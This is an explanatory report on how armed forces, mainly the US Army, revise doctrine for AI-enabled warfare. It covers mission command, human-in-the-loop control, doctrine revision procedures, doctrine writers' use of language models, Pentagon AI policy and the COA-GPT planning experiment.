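# Rewriting military doctrine for AI-enabled warfare

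## What doctrine is, and where rules and judgement sit in it

Military doctrine is the body of officially approved principles and procedures that guides how an armed force operates. Armed forces teach it, train on it and expect their leaders to apply it with judgement. It covers how to plan an attack, word an order, divide work within a headquarters and call for a medical helicopter. The discretion it leaves the reader ranges from none to nearly total. Armed forces now also use software that identifies vehicles in drone video, compares plans, drafts orders and, in certain weapons, picks a target and attacks it. A written rule or a person used to settle these matters, so an army that adopts the software has to decide again which choices a rule or a machine may settle and which a person must make.

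A decision rule states a condition and fixes either what the force does or who decides when that condition holds. For example, "If enemy armour crosses the canal, the reserve battalion moves to the bridge" fixes an action, while "Only the brigade commander may commit the reserve" fixes who decides. A brigade is a formation of a few thousand soldiers, commanded in the US Army by a colonel, and its headquarters is a convenient example of how rules, people and machines interact. Suppose a brigade has orders to cross a river before dawn and then pursue a retreating enemy.

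### How tightly doctrine binds

The US Army's manual on doctrine itself, *Doctrine Primer* (2019), describes doctrine as authoritative but says it "requires judgment in application". The Army sorts doctrine into principles, tactics, techniques, procedures, and terms and symbols, some of which leave more room for judgement than others. Tactics (how units stand and move in relation to each other) and techniques (such as bounding overwatch, in which one group moves while another covers it) describe ways of doing things, which leaders choose among and adapt. Procedures are prescribed, so the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation always has the same lines in the same order. Terms and map symbols are just as fixed, as are control measures (the boundaries and phase lines on a map that keep units from firing on each other) and whatever doctrine carries over from the law of war.

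Doctrine also differs from a concept, the Army's word for a proposal about how a force might fight, usually 5 to 15 years in the future. A concept must pass a series of tests before any of it enters doctrine, and units in the field work from doctrine alone. Much of the writing about AI in war describes a future force, so it belongs with concepts.

Besides doctrine, several kinds of instruction reach the brigade headquarters, and they bind in different ways. Law binds everyone, and no order can make an attack on civilians lawful. Policy is what a government or defence ministry decides about its own conduct, as in the US directive on autonomous weapons, and it binds the ministry's people until the ministry changes it. Orders bind whoever receives them, and the law backs the commander's authority to give them. Rules of engagement are orders from competent authority stating when, where and against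 whom soldiers may use force. They are often narrower than the law, so the brigade may have to hold fire on a riverside warehouse that it could lawfully shell. Standing procedures set a unit's routines, such as how often battalions report, and the colonel can change them at any time. A colonel who sets aside a tactic from a field manual breaks no rule, though a superior may ask why.

### Levels of war, command and control

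Soldiers distinguish three levels of war. At the strategic level, a government and its most senior commanders decide what the war is for and what resources to commit to it. At the operational level, a large headquarters combines battles into a campaign, deciding which rivers to cross, in what order, and with whose bridges. At the tactical level, the brigade and its battalions fight. Tactical decisions recur quickly and often, so they suit rules better than strategic decisions, which rarely repeat. But the levels affect each other, and a tactical mistake, such as misidentifying a vehicle near a neutral border, can become a strategic problem.

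U.S. Army doctrine treats command and control as two separate things. *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines command as the lawful authority that one person holds over subordinates. It includes making decisions and answering for them, and a commander may delegate the authority but not the responsibility. Control is the regulation of forces by collecting, processing and passing on information, and by keeping units in step. The Army regards command as more art than science and control as more science than art, because control deals with things that a staff can measure. Most military software therefore looks like an aid to control, but some tools classed as control also shape command decisions. For example, when a colonel sees three ranked crossing plans on a screen, other plans have already been excluded because of settings that somebody chose.

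### Why armies write rules and leave room for judgement

Rules save time. If the colonel moves the main effort from the northern crossing site to the southern one, subordinates who share a doctrine know without being told that artillery and supply priorities move too. The U.S. Army's primer uses much the same example to explain why common doctrine shortens orders. Rules also make people predictable to one another, so a battalion attached overnight can work beside strangers. Predictability matters more in a river crossing than in most operations, because engineers, guns and vehicles all queue at one place and a unit that improvises can block or shell its neighbour. The law of war and the rules of engagement serve to restrain people, setting limits in advance because someone frightened or angry is least able to work them out.

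Commanders need room for judgement, first because a force that solves a problem the same way every time teaches its opponent how to beat it. Radios also fail or get jammed, so a company commander may have to decide before anyone above can answer. And plans stop fitting the situation when a route turns to mud, fuel goes faster than expected, or the enemy is somewhere else. The U.S. Army argues in ADP 6-0 that no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them.

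One of the manual's examples is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots blew the force of 3,400 US paratroopers far from their drop zones. Without stopping to regroup, small parties cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they came across. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The example illustrates well how soldiers can keep pursuing a purpose after the plan has failed. But it is weak evidence, because the Army picked a case that ended well, and one such case doesn't show how often scattered soldiers acting on their own have died for nothing or wrecked somebody else's attack.

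### Mission command and detailed command

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Under detailed command, the commander prescribes the method and subordinates need approval to depart from it. At the river, a brigade using detailed command gives each battalion its route, its speed and its time on the bridge, and must approve any change. A brigade using mission command tells a battalion to hold the high ground on the far bank by first light, explains why it needs that ground, sets a boundary the battalion must not cross, and lets the battalion decide how to get there.

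The approach depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army expects commanders to write it themselves, in a brief paragraph plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Commander's intent is one of seven principles in ADP 6-0. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders (which specify the result but not the method), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

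Subordinates have a duty to exercise disciplined initiative. They follow the plan until it stops making sense, then judge whether departing from it would serve the commander's intent and whether the gain would outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If time allows, they report before departing from the plan. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a passing opportunity, the Army wants them to act, as long as they stay within the intent.

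The official definition of mission command ends with the words "appropriate to the situation". The Army treats control as something to adjust by phase, according to the risk, the unit's training, the trust between the people involved, the rules of engagement and how clear the legal and ethical questions are. River crossings and air assaults get closer control than pursuits. The imagined brigade would move from something near detailed command to something near mission command in a single night. Software built for only one of these styles of command would serve the brigade badly for half the operation.

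The idea began in Prussia. Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, and the reformers who rebuilt it concluded that officers in the field often knew more about a battle than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who keeps intervening takes on work that belongs to others. After wars with Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote the practice, called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888. The US Army traces its own version to its Field Service Regulations of 1905, which warned officers that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate".

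Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, find a less direct line of descent in the American case, with each generation using different battles to explain the idea. Reformers who had fought in the Civil War combined Prussian methods with American tactics, generals after the Second World War studied how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front, and more recent officers point to the armoured raids into Baghdad in 2003. The current push for mission command began in 2012, when General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper on it after centralised control had failed to keep pace in Iraq and Afghanistan.

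The Army then used "mission command" too broadly, applying it to a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported both, as Stenson and Crisco (2019) explained in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* when the present edition appeared. That edition brought back "command and control" as the name of the general activity and kept "mission command" for the Army's way of doing it. Many in the Army also found the idea "confusing or insincere" because what happened in units differed from what the doctrine promised, General Stephen Townsend said in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis. This matters for judging how AI will affect mission command, because the headquarters receiving the new tools may never have delegated as much as the manual calls for.

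The edition of 31 July 2019 appears to be still in force, and no later one has been found. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) treated it as current doctrine in December 2025. The *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (USAREUR-AF, 2026), an unofficial draft by a data team at US Army Europe and Africa, also lists the 2019 date, alongside newer dates for the manuals on operations (March 2025) and training (April 2024). The Army's basic text on delegation is therefore older than the language-model assistants its staffs have begun to use.

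### Four kinds of tool in one headquarters

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. It helps to distinguish four kinds of system when asking who decides.

The brigade's intelligence staff work with classifiers, which label what a sensor has picked up as a tank, truck or tractor, and with data-fusion software, which merges drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into one picture. Matei and Reed cite public reports that the Maven Smart System, a US platform of this sort, cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Ukraine's DELTA system handles drone video from an active front. The Maven figure does not measure how often the labels are right, and Wood and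 colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a supplier of such software, without scrutiny. Palantir also advertises automatic alerts that fire whenever a condition set by the user comes true, which means that whoever configures an alert is writing a decision rule.

Operations and supply staff use planning and optimisation software to compare courses of action (candidate plans for the mission), calculate how many vehicles can pass through each crossing site in an hour, and forecast when fuel will run short. Such tools date back to the 1970s. Developers first wrote the rules by hand as decision trees, but according to Wood and colleagues the tools now rely more on training with data. A pattern that a model has learned is much harder for an officer to dispute than a handwritten rule, because nobody wrote it down for the officer to read.

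Language-model assistants summarise reports, draft text and answer questions in ordinary language, and agents built on the same models carry out a chain of steps without a new instruction for each. An assistant might turn the colonel's notes into a draft order. An agent might check the state of the bridging equipment, find a section missing and rework the timetable. Matei and Reed propose that agents could refine options for a brigade staff, but they are not describing current practice. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, documented a more modest use, in which doctrine writers use AI to search for historical examples and get past a blank page.

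All these tools count as decision-support systems as long as a person then accepts or rejects the result. Such systems are software that sorts information or recommends a choice. An agent with permission to send the revised timetable to the battalions without that review is no longer a decision-support system.

US policy defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. At the river, a gun that protects the bridge from drones might work this way. So might an attack drone that completes its last stretch alone after jamming has cut the link to its operator. Wood and colleagues distinguish this case from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement and from swarms acting together.

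Writers often sort AI tools by where they fit in the observe-orient-decide-act cycle. The cycle comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a race in which each side repeatedly takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses and acts. Fusion software mostly helps with observing and orienting, ranked plans help with deciding, and autonomous weapons can complete the whole cycle by themselves.

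The brigade may not stay central for long. Jensen and Kwon note that the Army is shifting its focus from the brigade to the division, the next level up. Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's programme to put all of a headquarters' functions on one shared layer of data. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year, and it is now going to III Armored Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *next generation command and control* coverage. People further from the river will then make some of the choices described above. Officers and scholars disagree over whether such systems will strengthen or weaken mission command.

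### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about these tools use three labels for human control. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their approval before each action, and "on the loop" if they supervise the machine and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if the machine acts when nobody can approve or stop it.

The labels describe where a person stands in relation to an action, not how much thinking the person does. An officer in the brigade headquarters who approves forty target nominations in an hour is in the loop for every one, but she has ninety seconds for each and perhaps no evidence beyond what the software displays. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, may further reduce how much of her own judgement goes into each approval. The officer in charge of the gun at the bridge is only on the loop, but he may have spent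 the afternoon deciding which sector it covers, during which hours, what size and speed of object it can engage, and when it must hold fire for friendly helicopters. He may well have exercised more judgement than she has. Wood and colleagues make the related point that whether a use of force is permissible rarely depends on the system alone, and usually depends more on the context and the limits on use.

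Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which action one considers. An officer who approves each strike is in the loop for the strikes, but she was not in the loop earlier, when a classifier discarded hundreds of other objects as not worth showing her. That step depended on the judgement of whoever had set the classifier's threshold, possibly months before and in another country.

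## How armed forces write and revise doctrine for AI

Doctrine writers' choice between "must", "should" and "may" determines how much judgement is left to the people who act on the doctrine months later. US forces follow a set procedure for writing doctrine. AI strains that procedure because the software changes every few months, while a manual has traditionally taken years to write.

### What sets off a revision

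Wars, exercises, new equipment and political direction all prompt revisions to doctrine, and all four have come at once for small drones. The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which writes the US Army's broader manuals, gets weekly updates from specialists following the war in Ukraine, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. It also uses data from exercises in which soldiers test new equipment and formations. Political direction came in an executive order of 6 June 2025, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", and a memorandum from the defence secretary five weeks later. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) lists both as references, so the push for drones has reached computer security rules as well as tactics.

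Services use joint doctrine when they fight together, and the Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets the procedure for writing and revising it. Joint doctrine must be based on "extant capabilities", meaning what forces can already do, so an AI system that exists only as a funded programme cannot change the main text. The 2025 procedure lets writers cover such systems in chapters and appendices on emerging practices and possible future challenges.

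### Who drafts, reviews and signs

A division of the Joint Staff runs the process and appoints a lead agent to write the text. The lead agent may be a service, a Joint Staff directorate or a combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in one region or field, such as cyberspace). A sponsor within the Joint Staff makes sure the draft agrees with the guidance of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Technical reviewers can join the writing team, but the rules don't require any, so a team without an AI specialist could write a publication that touches on AI.

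A full revision nominally takes 300 days. The managers circulate a short directive with the scope, table of contents and deadlines, and the doctrine community has 28 days to comment. The writers then have 90 days to produce a draft. Review takes another 120 days, with 60 for written comments and 60 for answering them and settling disputes in a working group. The 300 days do not include the initial assessment or, apparently, legal review and signature.

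An organisation that wants to reject a passage files a "critical" comment, which needs a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. Acceptable grounds include a conflict with the law of war, a flaw that might contribute to friendly fire, a gap on an operationally important subject, and a conflict with policy. A draft that contradicts Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, or the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 would be open to objection on the last ground. The working group decides most points by consensus, though any voting member can call a vote. Absent members count as agreeing unless they object in writing. Organisations that lose a decision can appeal as far as the Joint Chiefs.

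The chairman signs the first volume of the top publication or delegates the signature. For the rest, the responsible directorate approves the text and the Joint Staff's director for joint force development signs it.

Substantive changes can take two shorter routes. A 100-day change covers limited updates, such as a new term or an outdated procedure, with 30 days to write and 30 to comment. An urgent change covers hazards to personnel, limitations that hurt operations, and sudden shifts in priorities or in senior leaders' guidance. If every step takes the full time allowed, about six weeks pass between the request and the working group. The joint system can therefore correct a paragraph quickly, but it has much more trouble with a tool that upsets assumptions running through a whole book. An AI planning assistant might do this to a manual that assumes staff compare two or three plans by hand.

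The Army has a separate process for its own manuals. The directorate at Fort Leavenworth handles broad subjects, and Centers of Excellence (the schools for manoeuvre, artillery, intelligence and so on) handle the detail. This process has often been slower than the joint timetable. Roosevelt reported in *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* that an earlier edition of FM 5-0, the manual on planning and running operations, took three years.

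NATO doctrine needs the agreement of governments as well as military staffs. Member states ratify a text before NATO issues it, and each can record reservations. Britain adopted the alliance's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5) and issued it in 2019 with British passages added. If Britain wants planning doctrine to cover AI tools, it can persuade its allies to change the shared text, which takes time, or write a national addition, which leaves its staffs working from slightly different instructions than the Germans or Americans beside them.

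New doctrine depends on training to change what soldiers do. Joint doctrine reaches training through the Universal Joint Task List, the approved set of tasks that commands use for planning, exercises and readiness reports. Each task cites a joint publication as its main source, so writers who revise a paragraph have to check that it still supports the tasks linked to it. U.S. Army doctrine reaches soldiers through schools and unit exercises. An earlier edition of *ATP 3-01.81*, the Army's manual on defending against drones, was meant as a foundation for training and school curricula. Units then send back comments. DVIDS's *TRADOC delivers new doctrine to equip junior leaders* quoted senior officers asking junior leaders what the manuals lacked.

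### Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1

A force often finds a gap in its doctrine before it knows how to fill it. In such cases the Joint Staff can use a joint doctrine note, a stopgap that is "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". A note normally takes about 100 days to produce. Managers review it every year, after which they may move its contents into a full publication or withdraw it. This arrangement suits AI because units can try out the ideas and raise complaints, and if a tool disappears after a year, nobody has to remove it from an authoritative text. But people often want doctrine most when two headquarters disagree about who does what, and a note has little authority to settle such disputes.

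The U.S. Air Force published *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 8 April 2025 and invited comments. The joint rule does not apply to the Air Force's own notes, and Self (2025), in *Air Force Doctrine Podcast*, introduced this one as the service's most recent doctrinal publication. Airmen may reasonably give it more weight than a joint note.

Self presented the note as an account of the promising role of AI in airpower, intended in part to make airmen of all ranks comfortable and capable with AI tools. This addresses the human side of human-machine teaming, the division of a task between people and software, because airmen have to learn what a tool does well. But they can become comfortable with a tool without becoming capable with it. Suppose an analyst is comfortable with a tool that labels aircraft on satellite images but can't tell when snow or camouflage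 has caused it to mislabel one. That analyst is more exposed to automation bias than a colleague who never trusted the tool.

The note cannot settle how much human involvement a particular attack needs, because that depends on policy, the rules of engagement and who holds engagement authority, none of which a doctrine note changes. A general text also cannot set an acceptable error rate, because that depends on the task. A commander might accept one wrong label in ten when choosing where to send a reconnaissance drone, but not when choosing what to bomb. Someone close to the mission also has to check the quality of the data, since a classifier trained on one region's vehicles may do worse in another.

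### The Army's drone manuals

The US Army now fields drones before writing doctrine for them. Soldiers receive new systems in stages, and doctrine writers revise tactics based on what the soldiers learn, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026). Richard Creed, who directs the doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth, said the Army can better judge what doctrine should contain once units have some expertise. This seems right for small drones, since a crew usually knows when it has lost one. It applies less well to software that nominates targets. A unit may never learn that the software missed a hidden launcher, so experience alone won't teach it much about such errors.

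Army field manuals cover broad subjects, and the Army techniques publications (ATPs) below them explain how to do particular tasks. Creed said that new ATPs prompt the writers to re-examine ideas in the field manuals. The main ATPs on drones are 3-01.81, on defending against them, and 3-90.51, on using small ones, which the Army was still finalising in March 2026. The Army is also expanding the sections on enemy drones in FM 2-0, its field manual on intelligence, and revising the tasks that individual soldiers must learn.

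In this case, the Army's general manual came out before the more specialized technique manuals. FM 3-0, the capstone manual on operations, was published in March 2025 and already included imperatives to "protect against constant observation" and to make contact with sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest possible element. It also had new examples from Ukraine. Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025) dates the new counter-drone manual to May 2025, two months later, and ATP 3-90.51 was still unpublished after a year. The Army describes lessons flowing in both directions, which fits the record better than the idea that changes in technique manuals force the rest to follow.

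ATP 3-01.81, the Army's counter-drone manual, is another example of how the pace of revision has changed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that the April 2017 edition already treated drones as a significant threat. The May 2025 edition covers active and passive defences and explains how units can fit counter-drone tasks into their training. By March 2026 the Army was revising it again.

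Armed forces also publish less formal guidance between editions of doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* is a handbook from its Center for Army Lessons Learned on how drones, helicopters and other airspace users can share the sky. It draws on exercises and expert advice, and its foreword asks readers to treat it as a "living document" and send in what they learn. The U.S. Army's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* dates the handbook to September 2025 and describes a plan for aircraft supporting a brigade in Poland. Ground troops there want drones overhead constantly, but helicopters also have to fly at defined periods, and the plan fits both into the same airspace. A fixed rule suits this problem well because a helicopter pilot and a drone operator can collide if each relies on their own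 judgement.

In 2026 a US counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, published a pocket guide for planners and operators. The guide turns higher doctrine into repeatable steps and includes lessons from real operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US task force publishes counter-UAS tactical reference guide*. Soldiers under attack by a drone have only seconds to respond, so they need a drill. But writing the steps meant making choices that the doctrine left open, and a soldier who knows only the guide won't know which ones.

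Quick revision can also produce unrealistic guidance. An appendix to the Army's updated tank platoon manual, ATP 3-20.15, includes diagrams of M1 Abrams tanks shooting down a drone with their main guns. Task & Purpose called the diagrams "a bit… optimistic" and noted that fighting in Ukraine had shown how hard it is for tank units to deal with drones. Online mockery of a few diagrams is not a test of the whole manual, but the diagrams show that adding drones to a manual is easier than working out what a tank platoon should do about them. Ukraine has revised its practice under far greater pressure, with the enemy testing each change within weeks.

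### Doctrine writers who use AI

Stenson reported that the Leavenworth directorate has a four-part plan for its own use of language models. Everyone gets basic training on approved tools, and each division has a "master gunner" with deeper expertise who helps the others. The course for new doctrine writers now covers AI, and the directorate is working with industry on a purpose-built tool. The writers began with CamoGPT, which was at first the only tool with access to controlled unclassified information. They now also use versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

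Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, told Task & Purpose that he asks a model to rewrite a passage at the reading level of a final-year school pupil. He also gives it 10, 20 or 30 reports from the field, asks what they have in common, and then has it search existing manuals for ideas that fit the pattern. The results often contain little the writers can use. On one occasion they kept only one sentence from three paragraphs, though McMahan thought it was a powerful one.

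Each of these uses can alter doctrine in small ways. Simplifying a sentence may remove the "normally" or "if time allows" that gave a commander discretion. Asking a model what thirty reports have in common can leave out the one unit that did something different and survived, which may be the one worth reading about. A careful writer will notice such omissions, and the stated safeguard is that people review every line a model produces. "I'm paid to check it", McMahan said. The most common error he sees is an invented source, such as a 1994 *Military Review* article attributed to a Colonel Jones who never wrote one. In another case, a model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they knew the subject.

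That last example is more reassuring about Leavenworth than about the wider plan. The new tool is supposed to help most at the Centers of Excellence, where people and time are scarce and a tired author, perhaps working outside his specialty, is most likely to miss a plausible error. The directorate has reported savings in research time but no figures for errors, and Creed himself thinks the check works only if the staff know their subject. The evidence also comes from the people who run the programme. It supports the claim that AI speeds up searching and editing, but doesn't yet show that manuals are better or reach soldiers sooner.

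### When software reads the manual

Doctrine writers could once assume that their readers had military training and would notice when a passage didn't fit the situation. Software now uses doctrine too. To mark the publication of Note 25-1, the Air Force used a commercial AI tool to turn it into a humanlike podcast conversation. McMahan's model searches the airspace manual on request. COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, drafts courses of action from prompts that include doctrine. Developers can also turn a sentence from a manual into a fixed condition in a program, such as an alert or a filter.

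Under the Joint Staff's procedure for urgent changes, managers "normally" give writers 14 days to draft, and may allow more. They "shall" then circulate the draft for three working days. A staff officer would see that only the first period is adjustable, but a developer building a tool to track publications might enter both as fixed deadlines. The tool would then flag a 20-day draft as late even if the managers had allowed the extra time.

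The same mistake would matter more in combat. Suppose the brigade at the river has software that scores crossing plans against FM 3-0, including the imperative about making contact with sensors or unmanned systems. The colonel might prefer to rely on surprise and send nothing ahead, because a drone over the far bank would warn the enemy. The colonel is free to do so, since an imperative in a field manual is doctrine and not an order. But if the software treats the imperative as a condition that plans must meet, the colonel's plan drops to the bottom of the list or never appears. The staff then see a low score or a missing plan, and can't easily trace it to one sentence in a manual.

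The risk of AI applying doctrine too literally can be exaggerated. Some doctrine, such as the medical evacuation request, is meant to be applied literally, and a language model can take account of words like "normally" where a hard-coded rule can't. The errors Leavenworth has described, an invented article and an obsolete edition, were cruder, and a person caught them before they did harm. Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a binding restriction as one consideration among several, which may be worse when the restriction protects civilians.

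The seriousness of a misread "should" depends mainly on what happens between the software's output and any action taken on it. The error is trivial in a podcast. It is a moderate risk in a draft plan, because officers will read the draft but may not know which plans the software discarded. It is serious in an agent that sends orders or changes a fire plan without review, because no reader is there to apply the judgement that the text relies on.

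Armed forces could test how a tool interprets doctrine before fielding it. They could give it the same situation several times, swapping "must", "should" and "may" in the relevant passage, and see whether its recommendations change as an experienced officer's would. They could include a superseded edition and check whether the tool still relies on it. They could also set a problem in which following the manual defeats the commander's intent, and see whether the tool proposes departing from the manual or leaves that option out. Doctrine writers could help both the tool and human readers by marking which sentences bind and which advise, and by stating the reason for each rule beside it.

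### Pressure to move faster

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force in all its components. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that staffing and committee cycles lasting months and years were unacceptable. He argued that moving too slowly puts national security at greater risk than "imperfect alignment" does, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) Hegseth was speaking of AI development, but his criticism also fits a 300-day joint doctrine revision. His case is strong where an old manual leaves soldiers without a defence against drones, but weaker where the delay comes from a lawyer or another service checking the draft for illegal orders and risks of friendly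 fire, since skipping that check would leave those faults in the doctrine.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November. Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, was to send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already holds if Congress passes no law in time.

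This leaves little time to revise doctrine, since a 300-day joint revision started on 4 December 2026 would end on 30 September 2027, the day before the command opens. A doctrine note or an urgent change would be easier to finish by then, so the new command may well start with provisional guidance.

The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, also want the Pentagon to use evidence from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. In a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk, they promised that systems would "not be declared ready on paper" and that each theatre could choose its own mix. Testing with real units is a better guide than a specification. But commanders in Europe and the Pacific who buy different drones will develop different habits, and a unit that moves between them may have to relearn some of its own. Success in a competition shows that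 a system performs, but doesn't settle who should have authority to use it.

For a report dated 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Most had taken at least initial steps towards following the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

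Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The six teams that identified risks may also be the more careful ones, since people who look for problems usually find some. The three teams that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying for doctrine. If the Army writes its manuals from what soldiers learn after equipment arrives, somebody has to record how the equipment behaved. Otherwise the writers will know only about the failures that users happened to notice.

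The tenets are an example of guidance with little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, although people building AI tools understood them to be important. The division that helps teach them had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and specify the duties and meeting schedule of the office overseeing AI. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

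## Planning with machine-generated options

A US Army headquarters plans most deliberate operations with the military decision-making process, a seven-step method in FM 5-0. Officers need hours to build a plan by hand, so a staff usually develops two or three and compares them closely. Software can now produce a plan in seconds, so the limit on how many options a staff can consider becomes the time experienced people have to check them.

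### The seven steps

The process starts with receipt of the mission, when the division's order to cross the river reaches the brigade. The staff collect maps and orders, work out how much time they have, and update their running estimates, each section's current assessment of its subject, such as fuel or enemy strength. A language model can summarise the order. Heininger (2025) reported in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the Army also expects AI to reduce the time staffs spend sifting data from a growing number of systems. The colonel decides how to divide the time. Under the usual Army rule, a headquarters keeps a third and leaves two-thirds to subordinates. If software saves the brigade two hours, the colonel can give them to the battalions or use them to look at more plans.

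In mission analysis, the staff study the division's order, the running estimates and what the brigade knows about the ground and the enemy. They list the order's stated and implied tasks (a crossing implies clearing mines from the banks), separate facts from assumptions, and draft a mission statement. Software can pull tasks out of a long order and merge sensor reports into one picture. The colonel approves the mission statement, writes the commander's intent, tells the staff what kinds of plan to explore, and sets the criteria for comparing them.

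The staff then develop courses of action from that guidance. They compare the strength of the two sides, assign units to tasks and sketch each plan. Language models can now draft such plans. FM 5-0 requires every plan to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. "Acceptable" means the likely gain justifies the cost and risk, so the colonel has to apply that test even if a machine drafted the plan.

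In course-of-action analysis, the staff war-game each plan against their estimate of what the enemy may do. They talk or play through the plan as action, reaction and counteraction, noting where it fails and when the commander will face a decision. Software can run a plan hundreds of times in a simulation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype for large headquarters that is meant to war-game plans automatically and draft orders from them. The commander still has to decide which enemy responses to test, because a plan that succeeds in every simulation against a passive enemy may fail against one that destroys a bridge the plan depends on.

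During comparison, the staff use the war-game results to score the plans against the criteria from mission analysis, often in a table, and recommend one. A spreadsheet can add up the scores, and newer tools can update them whenever a fuel report changes. The colonel decides how much each criterion should count.

At approval, the staff brief their recommendation, and software can answer questions or show what happens if the crossing starts an hour later. The colonel can choose a plan, change it, combine two or reject them all, and must accept the risk of that choice. The staff then turn the approved plan into an order, with annexes for artillery, engineers and supply. A language model can draft these and check that their times and grid references agree. Once the colonel reviews and signs the order, the battalions must follow it, including any mistakes in the annexes.

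### How COA-GPT makes a plan

COA-GPT is an experimental planner from the Army Research Laboratory. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described a version that used GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, with a related model for map images. They wrote a standing prompt that gives the model its role, some doctrine, the commands it may issue and the format for its answer. They didn't train either model on military data.

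The doctrine is very short. It names six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, with a sentence or two of comment. The user adds the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. The model returns a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The only two commands are to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, and to attack a particular enemy unit. The user can type objections, and the model revises the plan. Once the user approves the plan, the system simulates it and reports the results.

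The prompt also includes an instruction to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. That covers most of the Army's list, and the requirement to give every unit a command partly covers "complete". But the model is justifying its own plan, and a staff officer would still have to check whether the justification is true.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in StarCraft II, a strategy game that the Army had modified so its units represented tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. For every version of the system, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times.

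The text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by playing it, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. The researchers then gave the same two comments on each plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to leave one bridge to the scouts and split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. Scores rose and varied less after the comments. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below the average of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

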